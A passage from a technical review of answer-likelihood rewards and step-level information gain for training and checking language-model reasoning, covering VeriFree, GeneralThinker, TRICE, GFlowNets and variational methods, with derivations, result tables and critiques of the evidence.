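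The third test altered GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-4 rewrote solutions so that every multiplication was wrong (in one, 12 × 2 = 46), and the researchers filtered the data so that every failed trace contained both a multiplication and a subtraction, while no successful trace contained either. The average information gain was 0.026 for multiplication and about 1 for each of the other operations. The outcome reward model gave low probabilities after both multiplication (0.024) and subtraction (0.013), because the faulty multiplications and correct subtractions always appeared together in its training data.

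Information gain gave the correct result for subtraction, but the theorem does not explain why. Every subtraction in these data shares a trace with a wrong multiplication, and in all three examples that Ton and colleagues print, the subtraction comes after the multiplication. In a problem about free ice cream cones, the trace computes 6 × 10 = 72 and then 72 − 50 = 22, although the answer is 10. The theorem predicts no gain from a subtraction that follows a wrong multiplication, yet subtractions gained 1.06 on average.

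### Steps that people marked as wrong

OpenAI's PRM800K data set contains naturally occurring mistakes in GPT-4's solutions to competition problems. Annotators marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, where neutral means ambiguous, or technically valid but poor. With GPT-2 as supervisor, average information gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for incorrect steps and −0.011 for neutral steps. Ton and colleagues describe the incorrect steps as showing low or negative gain, but the average for incorrect steps is positive and higher than for neutral steps.

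For single steps, the results of three of the tests were:

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Faulty steps flagged | Sound steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer lists, 150 rule | Information gain | 96% | 98% | 6% |
| | Outcome reward model | 77% | 98% | 54% |
| | Math-Shepherd | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered GSM8K | Information gain | 72% | 95% | 62% |
| | Outcome reward model | 58% | 100% | 100% |
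| PRM800K | Information gain | 74% | 84% | 37% |
| | Outcome reward model | 69% | 55% | 18% |

The advantage shrinks as the errors become more natural. On PRM800K, information gain flagged more of the faulty steps but also twice as many sound ones. Half the steps in the test set were faulty, a larger share than is usual in real solutions. If one step in ten were faulty, information gain would correctly flag about 8 of every 100 steps and wrongly flag about 33.

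These are the only figures here that bear on whether a positive gain shows that a step is valid, and they give the claim little support. A wrong step can still help predict the correct answer. One of Llama's arithmetic traces gives $3x$ as 153,770 instead of 153,870, then adds correctly to reach 335,206 instead of 335,306. The first step is wrong but still leads to an answer with only one wrong digit, so it would probably show a large gain. By contrast, the random corruption in the integer lists removed information as well as making steps wrong, which made the errors easier for the method to detect.

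### Finding the first error

The PRM800K test judges each step separately, whereas ProcessBench tests whether a method can find the first error in a solution. *NCV* (2025), a paper on checking solutions piece by piece, describes ProcessBench as a set of 3,400 step-by-step solutions, from elementary word problems to olympiad level, in which several experts marked the first wrong step or confirmed that there was none. Ton and colleagues report no results on it, so their evidence on whether information gain locates errors comes mainly from the planted failures and the three-line sums.

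Results from related methods suggest that finding faulty steps is hard without human labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score on ProcessBench for a step grader trained on pseudo-labels, which are generated automatically instead of by annotators. The strongest grader in that comparison was trained on large-scale annotation of individual steps. Neither grader uses information gain, but a method based on information gain would also have to work without human labels.

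A drop in the gain may also come later than the mistake that caused it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step where an error begins from the step where it becomes visible. Suppose a trace misreads "twice as many pages as yesterday" as "two more pages than yesterday". If the scoring model has not already worked out the later steps, the probability of the reference answer may barely change at this line and fall only when a later subtraction produces an impossible total. The subtraction would then be identified as the faulty step. The paper's method tries to trace failures back to their origin. On the easiest part of ProcessBench, it found the first error in 68–81% of the flawed solutions, depending on the setting.

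### How right and wrong traces differ

There is broader evidence that gain is associated with a correct final answer. Guo took nearly 5,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions in seven subjects, and had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B solve them. A third model, Qwen3-8B, then read each solution one step at a time. Guo averaged the entropy over the tokens of the reference answer, supplied by teacher forcing, and so needed no list of candidate answers. Because solutions differ in length, Guo rescaled their curves to a common number of steps before averaging them.

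Entropy fell along traces that ended correctly. On the easier subjects it also fell along traces that ended wrongly, though it stayed higher throughout. Wrong traces were longer on average. In the human solutions, entropy dropped sharply over the first few steps and then levelled off. Guo suggests discarding any trace whose entropy does not fall, but does not test the rule. Qwen3-8B often gave the reference answer a higher probability along the traces that ended wrongly, which is more troubling for rewards based on likelihood.

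*Think or Not?* uses a fixed set of candidate answers. After each paragraph of QwQ-32B's reasoning, the researchers append a request for the final answer and read the candidates' probabilities from the model's next-token prediction. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, the entropy of these probabilities gradually separated right from wrong traces. On CommonsenseQA, most of the fall in entropy came early, and the model ended up more confident when it skipped the reasoning.

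Before the first reasoning step, QwQ-32B already had lower entropy and gave the correct option a higher probability on questions it later answered correctly than on those it got wrong, especially in MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. The steps can't have caused that difference, so comparing the final levels of the curves for correct and incorrect answers overstates what the reasoning contributed.

Entropy can also fall while the right answer becomes less likely, as in the example of the four suppliers. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) state the condition that rules this out on average: steps that lower entropy must, in expectation, raise the log-probability of the valid answers. They tested sixteen open models on four benchmarks and found that it did not hold reliably in base models, which have had no training beyond general text prediction.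 The condition generally held better after training on worked solutions or reasoning, but could weaken again when problems were too hard for the model.

They also object that Ton and colleagues assume this link between steps and the right answer without deriving it. This objection applies more to the theory than to the estimates, because the supervisor learns the link directly from correct answers.

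### Uncertainty about the trace's own words

Another line of work measures how uncertain a model was about each word of the trace as it wrote it. This entropy is easily confused with uncertainty about the answer. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, add up the token entropies within a step and prove that the total limits what the step can contribute:

$$I(S_j; A \mid \text{all other steps}) \le H(S_j \mid S_{<j})$$

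The bound applies to Shannon information but not to usable information. A model may write "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68" with near certainty, so the line has almost no entropy, but a scorer may still need it.

In a trial on 50 problems, Li and colleagues used a skip marker in place of the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered as accurately as before. Removing random steps began to lower accuracy at 40%, and removing high-entropy steps lowered it immediately. Removing the same 80% of low-entropy steps did not lower this model's accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems, but its accuracy on AIME 2024, a harder school competition, fell from 63% to 57%. A 14-billion-parameter version lost about seven points on both the 2024 and the 2025 competition. Each competition has only 30 problems, so a seven-point drop is about two problems.

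*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found no such advantage. When at least half of the trace from gpt-oss-20b was removed on AIME 2025, random removal preserved 78–90% of the original performance, while removing low-entropy text preserved 40–79%. Across several model families, no entropy rule did significantly better than random removal. This study removed sentences, whereas Li and colleagues removed longer steps and left a marker in each gap, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither experiment tests whether entropy identifies faulty steps. A model can generate a mistake with very low entropy, and step entropy would then mark it as redundant.

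Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, audited this kind of entropy in models of up to 3 billion parameters. When a model writes "Wait, the total is 12", its entropy combines uncertainty about whether to use a connective, which connective to use, and which number to give. Connectives and formatting made up 26–41% of the highest-entropy fifth of tokens in models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model. In one distilled model, the choice of connective carried more than one bit of information about the next content word, so connectives are not just noise. Even so, high total entropy does not show that the model was uncertain about the substance of its reasoning.

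The audit also found a flaw in experiments that shorten a trace and ask the model to answer from what remains. Many traces state the final answer in prose before presenting it formally, so the model could simply copy it. Keeping only the last half of each trace gave 75.1% accuracy on GSM8K, almost the same as the full trace's 75.5%. When Papamichalis and Ruane deleted these statements and the last sentence, accuracy with the full trace fell to 41.2%, and no method of scoring individual tokens did better than keeping a random unbroken stretch of text. The deletion also removed some real reasoning, which exaggerates the effect of copying, but it missed some paraphrased answers, which hides part of that effect.

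Copying also affects measures of answer likelihood. In the solution that Guo prints, the fifth and last step contains the reference answer, 1/11, and the third line of the Llama test is the answer to the problem. A gain on such a line shows mainly that the line contains the reference answer, which a string comparison could also show.

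## The probability of the reference answer as a reward for a whole trace

A trainer who cannot locate the faulty step can still reward the whole trace. In VeriFree, Zhou and colleagues' method, the reward is the probability of the reference answer. The policy stops where its answer would begin, and the trainer computes the probability that the policy would write the reference answer there. If exactly one answer string counts as correct, this probability equals the average reward that an exact-match checker would give. The trainer reinforces the trace if its reward is above the average for the other traces on the same question. The trainer also teaches the policy to write the reference answer after the trace, with a weight equal to the reward.

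### Why the probability equals the average verdict

Suppose a checker gives 1 when the sampled answer $a$ is the string $a^*$ and 0 otherwise. For a fixed trace, the average of this reward over all the answers the policy might write is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\big] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid q,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\} = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q,z)$$

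Every term in the sum is zero except the one for $a^*$. Averaging over traces then gives both rewards the same training objective. The scored string has to include whatever marks the end of the answer, because otherwise the probability of "6" could also cover "60" and "6.5", which the checker rejects.

The sampled reward is a noisy measurement of the computed one. If a trace gives the reference answer a probability of 0.3, the sampled reward is 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The computed reward is 0.3 every time, so it has no variance from answer sampling.

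VeriFree removes the variance that comes from sampling answers, but not the variance that comes from differences between traces. Suppose half of the policy's traces give the reference answer a probability of 0.3 and half give it 0.1. The 0/1 reward then has a variance of 0.16, of which 0.15 comes from sampling answers and 0.01 from differences between traces. If half of the traces instead give a probability of 0.99 and half give 0.01, the total variance is 0.25, and answer sampling contributes only about 0.01 of it. A trace that has already stated its conclusion in prose nearly determines the answer, so VeriFree has little noise to remove.

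### One gradient term for the trace, one for the answer

Training uses the gradient of the objective $\sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid q)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid q,z)$. Both factors depend on the policy's weights, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\Big[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid q,z)\big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid q)}_{\text{trace}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q,z)}_{\text{answer}}\big)\Big]$$

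The trace term is an ordinary policy gradient with the probability as its reward. The answer term is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, conditioned on the trace and weighted by the reward.

For a given trace, an exact-match checker multiplies the same bracket by 1 if the sampled answer matches and by 0 if it does not. VeriFree multiplies it by the probability of a match. The two estimates therefore have the same average, and VeriFree's cannot have greater variance. Statisticians call replacing a random quantity with its average, given what is already known, *Rao-Blackwellization*. Yang and colleagues state the result for exact matching with a unique answer string. The reduction in variance may be small or zero.

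In practice, Zhou and colleagues sample eight traces per question and subtract the leave-one-out baseline, but only from the trace term:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[(R_i - b_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid q) + R_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z_i)\Big]$$

$G$ is the number of traces, $R_i$ is the reward of trace $i$, and $b_i$ is its baseline. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only for text that the policy sampled. The reference answer comes from the data set, so subtracting a baseline from its term would bias the gradient. The answer term therefore always pushes the probability of the reference answer up, by varying amounts.

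Zhou and colleagues argue that this varying weight helps avoid teaching the model to ignore its own reasoning. In their example, a trace takes away 2 apples and gets a total of 7, but the reference answer is 6. Two earlier methods, which maximise a log-likelihood instead, give the answer term a fixed weight of 1, so they would train the model to write "6" after reasoning that concluded "7". If the probability of "6" after this trace is 0.02, VeriFree gives the answer term a weight of 0.02, a fiftieth of theirs.

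The argument is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and none of their ablations changes only the weight. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that log-likelihood rewards led to about the same accuracy on mathematics as VeriFree's reward when the model gave its most likely answer, but lower accuracy when it sampled one. The protection also depends on the policy basing its answer on its trace. A policy that has memorised the answer might give "6" a probability of 0.9 after the same faulty subtraction, and VeriFree would then train it on the mismatch at almost full weight.

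### Where to cut the text

Replacing the answer in a trace can change the tokens where the new answer joins the preceding text. The VeriFree prompt asks for the final answer after the word "answer" in angle brackets, so the obvious place to cut is after the closing bracket. However, a tokenizer may treat that bracket differently depending on the characters around it. The trainer would then reinforce a sequence of tokens that the policy never sampled, even though the text of the trace looks the same.

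Zhou and colleagues cut one character earlier, after the "r" of "answer". Standard vocabularies have no token that contains an "r" followed by a closing bracket, so a token boundary always falls there. A new special token could also mark the boundary, but they feared it would harm performance because the base model would never have seen it. When they cut at the full tag instead, training became unstable for the smallest model, and the model reached lower accuracy.

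### Results on Qwen3

Zhou and colleagues trained three base models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family on about 61,000 questions from many fields. They kept only questions whose reference answer had fewer than seven tokens, and used a larger model to filter out poor data. For comparison, they trained the same models with a verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to judge whether an answer matches the reference. The multiple-choice tests included SuperGPQA and GPQA, which contain graduate-level questions. SuperGPQA covers 285 disciplines.

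| Model | Test | Before training (%) | Model verifier (%) | VeriFree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| | SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| | GPQA | 17.7 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| 4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| | SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| | GPQA | 24.7 | 44.4 | 42.4 |
| 8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| | GPQA | 38.9 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

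VeriFree roughly matched the verifier on the two broad tests but scored lower on GPQA for the smaller models. Some of the improvement over the base models probably comes from learning to finish and present an answer, since the 1.7B model's initial 17.7% on GPQA is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Results in mathematics were uneven. With the 8B model, VeriFree beat verifier-based training on AIME 2024 (25.2% against 17.8%) and OlympiadBench (50.2% against 41.8%). On Minerva Math, a set of quantitative science problems, it scored 30.5%, below both verifier-based training (39.0%) and the untrained model (38.2%). A model trained without any mathematical questions still improved on mathematics, which suggests that some of what it learned applies beyond the subjects it was trained on.

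The 8B model also learned faster with VeriFree than with the verifier, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the lower variance of the gradient. The theorem does not cover that comparison because it concerns an exact-match checker. The verifier in the experiment accepts equivalent answers, and the baseline's reward also included penalties for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length. Any of these differences could have affected how fast the model learned.

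During the same run, the average probability of the reference answer correlated at 0.82 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the probability measures reasoning ability well. But two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither predicts the other well on a particular question. The ablation of the baseline is more informative, since the 1.7B model ended more than 3% lower on MMLU-Pro without leave-one-out subtraction.

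### Tests by other groups

Kwiatkowski and colleagues came closer to testing the theorem, because they compared the probability reward with a 0/1 reward for producing the reference answer. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on MATH and on DeepScaleR, a larger set of mathematics problems with short answers. When the models gave their likeliest answer, those trained with the probability reward scored 0.4 to 3.2 points higher. When the answers were sampled, the two rewards did equally well for Llama, and the 0/1 reward did better by about two points for Qwen. One would expect results this close from two rewards with the same average, and the probability reward's lower variance did not consistently help, at least with 32 traces per question. On long answers, where the raw probability is close to zero, models trained with the probability reward barely improved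 in most runs.

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* reports a less favourable comparison on Qwen3 base models. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA:

| Training data | Model | Exact match (%) | Model verifier (%) | VeriFree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 4B | 46.5 | 47.7 | 44.9 |
| | 8B | 49.5 | 51.8 | 48.4 |
| Mathematics | 4B | 40.5 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
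| | 8B | 44.7 | 50.3 | 48.5 |

Lower variance could explain why VeriFree beat exact match after training on mathematics, but not why it did worse after training on general questions. The paper selected its general questions by subject and level, whereas Zhou and colleagues selected theirs for short answers, which suit a raw probability. The paper also describes VeriFree's reward as a perplexity, so it may not have used exactly the same formula. In one set of runs, VeriFree took 58.7 hours, compared with 57.5 for the model verifier and 45.2 for exact match. This counts against Zhou and colleagues' claim that their method needs less computing, although it does save the memory a verifier would occupy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, adds that the same method gets different scores in papers that grade their tests differently, so absolute scores are hard to compare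 across papers.

### A likelihood reward beside a binary one

In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) compared a binary reward with a likelihood reward on the same set of about 21,000 questions in mathematics and other fields. Their likelihood reward is the logarithm of the reference answer's probability. They treat this reward as a fixed number when computing the gradient, so their method, unlike VeriFree, has no separate term that trains the model on the reference answer.

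Their full method, GeneralThinker, also adjusts the credit of individual tokens. The current policy rereads the trace with the reference answer included in the prompt. A token gets more credit if this makes it more probable than it was for the original model, which did not see the answer. The trainer standardises these differences within each trace, clips the extremes and scales them to a number $\omega_t$ between −1 and 1. Token $t$ then has the advantage

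$$\hat A_t = \hat A + \lambda\,|\hat A|\,\omega_t$$

where $\hat A$ is the advantage of the whole trace. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value they chose, a token's advantage differs from that of its trace by at most 10% and can never change sign.

The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over seven tests in mathematics and science and four general tests, were:

| Training reward | Mathematics and science (%) | General (%) |
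|---|---|---|
| None | 28.76 | 31.21 |
| Binary | 31.48 | 34.56 |
| Log-likelihood | 31.49 | 36.37 |
| Log-likelihood with token credit, λ = 0.05 | 31.41 | 34.51 |
| The same, λ = 0.1 | 33.97 | 37.04 |
| The same, λ = 0.2 | 32.25 | 34.96 |
| The same, λ = 0.4 | 32.43 | 33.96 |

The likelihood reward matched the binary one in mathematics and science and beat it by 1.8 points on the general tests. Piao and Park conclude that the likelihood reward is more useful for general questions. Their token-credit results cast some doubt on the size of that lead. The score on the general tests is 36.37% when λ is 0 and 37.04% when it is 0.1, but 34.51% when it is 0.05. This dip of about two points looks more like variation between runs than an effect of λ, and it is as large as the likelihood reward's lead. More than half of the full method's gain in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, a competition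 set of 40 problems on which it solved four more than the likelihood reward alone. Piao and Park acknowledge that the token signal may favour formatting or words that reveal the answer over steps that contributed to it.

GeneralThinker keeps the two rewards separate, but *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* averages a rule-based 0/1 reward with its own likelihood-based one. In all four combinations of model and training data, the combined reward scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than the better of the two rewards used alone. A rule can match equivalent formulas, and the likelihood still gives different rewards to attempts that the rule rejects.

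### When more than one string is right

VeriFree's equality with the average verdict fails as soon as a verifier would accept a second string. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of acceptable answers, a perfect verifier's average reward for a trace is

$$\sum_{a \in \mathcal{C}} \pi_\theta(a \mid q,z) = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q,z) + \sum_{a \in \mathcal{C},\, a \neq a^*} \pi_\theta(a \mid q,z)$$

VeriFree counts only the first term on the right, so it can rank traces in the wrong order. Suppose one trace gives "8/5" a probability of 0.3 and never leads to "1.6", while another gives "8/5" 0.1 and "1.6" 0.8. The verifier would accept the second trace's answer 90% of the time and the first's 30%, but VeriFree gives the first trace three times the reward of the second. The lower variance shown by the variance theorem does not correct this ranking. The answer term makes the problem worse by training the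 policy towards the reference wording even when its answer was already correct.

A model's answer may differ only slightly from the reference answer. When asked which objects astronomers measure with the period-luminosity relation, the model trained by Zhou and colleagues answered "Cepheid variables", while the reference answer was "cepheid variable stars". *Checking the Checkers* describes replacing a model verifier with exact match as trading false positives for false negatives.

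Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting equivalent answers to 12,000 mathematics problems. A stronger model generated candidates, and a rule-based checker kept the correct ones. Adding these answers to VeriFree's training data improved the 1.7B model's results only slightly. But mathematical answers have few common forms, so this is weak evidence about questions like the tenant's, where a correct reply can start with either "Yes" or "No".

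## Reasoning traces as latent variables

VeriFree raises the average probability of the reference answer over the policy's traces. An older line of work raises the logarithm of the same average. It treats the reasoning trace that connects each question to its reference answer as a *latent variable*, a quantity that shaped the data but is missing from them. Statisticians have standard tools for fitting models with latent variables, and the methods below adapt them to language models.

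### The likelihood of an answer over all traces

The probability that the policy reaches the reference answer by any route is its *marginal likelihood*:

$$\bar\pi_\theta(a^* \mid q) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid q)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)$$

This differs from the probability of writing the answer after the question with no trace in between. The training objective is to maximise the average of $\log \bar\pi_\theta(a^* \mid q)$ over the questions.

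For a single question, the same policy maximises the reference answer's average probability and the logarithm of that average, as Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*. Across many questions, the logarithm changes how much each one counts. Raising the average probability from 1% to 2% on one question adds 0.01 to VeriFree's objective and 0.69 to the logarithmic one. Raising it from 50% to 51% on another also adds 0.01 to the first, but only 0.02 to the second.

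*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by VeriFree's lead authors, takes up this point. It shows that, compared with the logarithmic objective, a 0/1 reward weights each question's trace gradient by the policy's current accuracy $p$ on it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the weight to $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Under either rule, a question with 90% accuracy gets nine times the weight of one with 10%. The paper calls this a bias towards easier questions. The logarithmic objective also has a drawback, because it gives full weight to questions with wrong reference answers, which look just like very hard questions.

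### Two lower bounds

There are too many possible traces to sum over. VeriFree can estimate its objective without bias from a few samples, but the logarithm of a sampled average tends to underestimate the true log-likelihood. The latent-variable methods therefore maximise a *lower bound*, a quantity that never exceeds the true log-likelihood and can be estimated from samples.

The simplest bound comes from *Jensen's inequality*. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

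$$\log \bar\pi_\theta(a^* \mid q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)\big]$$

Suppose the policy writes one of two traces, each half the time, and they give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The average probability is 0.455, and its natural logarithm is −0.79. The average of the two logarithms, which is the lower bound, is −2.36 because the bad trace's logarithm is −4.61. Maximising this bound therefore depends heavily on avoiding the worst traces, even though the policy already succeeds almost half the time.

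Sampling several traces and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound. In the example, the expected values are:

| Traces averaged before the logarithm | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | −2.36 | −1.57 | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.79 |

A bound can also be tightened by drawing the traces from a better distribution. A *proposal* $\mu(z \mid q, a^*)$ is any distribution over traces, and it may depend on the reference answer. (Papers usually write it as $q$.) Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by $\mu$ turns the sum into an average over the proposal, and Jensen's inequality then gives the *evidence lower bound*:

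$$\log \sum_z \mu(z \mid q, a^*)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid q)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)}{\mu(z \mid q, a^*)} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(z \mid q, a^*)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(z \mid q)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The first term on the right favours traces that lead to the reference answer, and the second penalises traces that the policy would be unlikely to write from the question alone. If the proposal in the example always chose the good trace, the first term would be −0.11 and the second would subtract 0.69. This gives a bound of −0.80, which is almost exact.

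The bound is exact when the proposal equals the *posterior*, the distribution of the policy's traces given that they produced the reference answer:

$$\pi_\theta(z \mid q, a^*) = \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid q)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)}{\bar\pi_\theta(a^* \mid q)}$$

Here the good trace has a posterior probability of 0.989. If the proposal is the policy itself, the penalty is zero and the bound reduces to Jensen's bound. The methods differ mainly in which proposal they use between the posterior and the policy, and in how they estimate the result.

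### Keeping the traces that succeed

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, tried to sample from the posterior itself. Their method, TRICE, takes the answer from the end of the trace, so a trace ending in "The answer is (a)" gives (a) a probability of 1 and every other answer 0. The posterior therefore consists of the policy's traces that reach the correct answer. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid q)$ over these traces. TRICE still needs a string comparison to identify the correct traces.

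TRICE stores one trace per question. On each visit to the question, the policy writes a new trace without seeing the answer, and the new trace replaces the stored one if it reaches the reference answer. Training then makes the stored trace more probable if it is successful. A refinement also makes new traces that fail less probable, which reduces the variance of the gradient. The scheme is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates a distribution by repeatedly revising a sample.

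The first stored trace may come from a prompt that reveals the answer. This hinted trace lasts only until the policy succeeds without the hint, but that can take a long time on a hard question. If the policy succeeds once in 200 attempts, the average wait is 200 visits, and the policy trains on a successful hinted trace on each visit.

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model. They kept the model's weights fixed and tuned a set of vectors placed before the prompt. On the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE reached 72.8% accuracy. Rejection sampling, which draws several traces and trains on the successful ones, reached 64.6%. STaR, an earlier method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own successful traces, reached 62.0%. On GSM8K, rejection sampling scored higher, with 77.9% to TRICE's 74.7%, although Phan and colleagues claim in their closing discussion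 that TRICE outperformed it on both benchmarks. They acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate the reasoning in the traces, and that TRICE sometimes produced right answers for wrong reasons.

### When the proposal knows the answer

A proposal conditioned on the answer can produce successful traces for questions where the policy almost never does. But it can also produce traces that only look like justifications. For the question "What is 17 × 24?", it could produce a faulty multiplication and then state 408. The reference answer is very probable after that trace, even though the multiplication doesn't support it.

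Phan and colleagues ran into this problem with *reweighted wake-sleep*, which they tried before settling on TRICE. This method trains a proposal alongside the policy and weights each successful trace by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the proposal. Each token multiplies this ratio by a factor that is usually below one, so longer traces tended to get smaller weights. In some runs, both models ended up writing empty traces.

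Careful tuning sometimes fixed this, but the proposal then learned to copy the policy's reasoning, mistakes included, and paste in the correct final answer. In one run, the divergence between proposal and policy was about 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) up to the final answer and about 42.5 nats in the final answer, which means the policy would almost never have written those answers after that reasoning. In principle, the ratio penalises such traces severely. But the method rescales the weights within each batch, so when every successful trace in a batch has a pasted answer, those traces still share all the weight.

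A proposal distribution may legitimately use the reference answer to find traces in the posterior, which are traces that the policy could have written from the question alone and that reach the answer. But training the policy on traces that depend on knowing the answer in advance teaches it to state conclusions that its reasoning has not reached, and it will not have the answer when it is given a new question.

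### Hiding the answer from the sampler

In their reasoning tasks, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, left the answer out of the sampler's prompt. They used *generative flow networks* (GFlowNets), a form of reinforcement learning that trains a model to sample outputs in proportion to their reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few outputs with the highest reward. Their reward is the base model's probability for the question, trace and reference answer as one text. For a fixed question and answer, this is proportional to the trace's posterior probability.

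*Amortized* inference does the search for suitable traces once, during training, so that the model can later generate one in a single pass. On reasoning tasks, the sampler's prompt contains only the question, so the sampler can't copy the reference answer, which affects it only through the reward. When the task is to supply a missing sentence in a story, the prompt also contains the ending, because a user would have the ending too.

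In their arithmetic test, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, added and subtracted integers using a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time. The training problems contained three or four numbers. Accuracy on new problems was:

| Training | Four numbers (%) | Five numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on calculator traces | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | 13.7 | 5.6 |
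| GFlowNet | 75.4 | 40.7 |

On this test, the traces from PPO earned high likelihood rewards but did not contain valid calls to the calculator. Hu and colleagues blame this partly on the scorer, which could not tell good traces from bad ones, and they argue that matching the whole distribution makes training less vulnerable to such errors. The GFlowNet's accuracy shows that the way a method uses the reward also matters.

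### Teaching a hinted proposal from unhinted traces

Zhou and colleagues went back to a separate proposal with the answer in its prompt, but changed how it learns. Maximising the evidence lower bound over the proposal minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \text{posterior})$, with traces drawn from the proposal. This worked poorly in their pilot experiments, and they warn of shortcuts such as leaking answer tokens into the trace. They therefore minimise the *forward* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior} \,\|\, \mu)$, with traces drawn from the policy. The proposal's weights $\phi$ move in the direction

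$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{w_m}{\sum_j w_j}\,\nabla_\phi \log \mu_\phi(z_m \mid q, a^*), \qquad z_m \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)$$

where $w_m$ is the probability of a correct answer after trace $z_m$. In other words, the policy writes $M$ traces without a hint, and the proposal learns to reproduce the successful ones when given the hint. It never trains on a trace whose writer had seen the answer. The drawback is that a question which the policy never solves provides no training signal, so the proposal has to carry over what it learned from easier ones.

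A second safeguard applies when the proposal's traces are used to train the final model. Each trace is weighted by its estimated chance of leading to a correct answer, multiplied by the ratio of its probability under the initial reasoning model to its probability under the proposal. A trace that is likely only with the hint gets a lower weight. Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, because their product over thousands of tokens is very noisy. This introduces some bias, but it should remove the preference for short traces that spoiled the earlier wake-sleep runs. It also weakens the protection against pasting, since one suspicious line has little effect on the mean over a long trace.

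The main experiments used about 17,000 mathematics and programming questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview. For Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 51.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on these traces and 55.7% with the variational method. Accuracy was 48.2% when the initial reasoning model generated the extra traces without a hint, so the hint added 7.5 points. The 55.7% version used verifiers to estimate the chance of a correct answer. A version that instead used the reference answer's probability per token scored 55.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the verifier. Both versions still relied on traces from stronger models.

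The paper also shows a limit of VeriFree's variance theorem, which assumes a single correct string. With several acceptable answers, one can estimate their combined probability by choosing one at random and multiplying its probability by the number of acceptable answers. For ten answers with a combined probability of 0.5, the variance of this estimate can reach 2.25, compared with 0.25 for sampling an answer and checking it. The likelihood estimate therefore loses its guaranteed advantage when a question has many right answers, and its worst-case variance is often much higher than that of sampling and checking.

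### The policy as its own proposal

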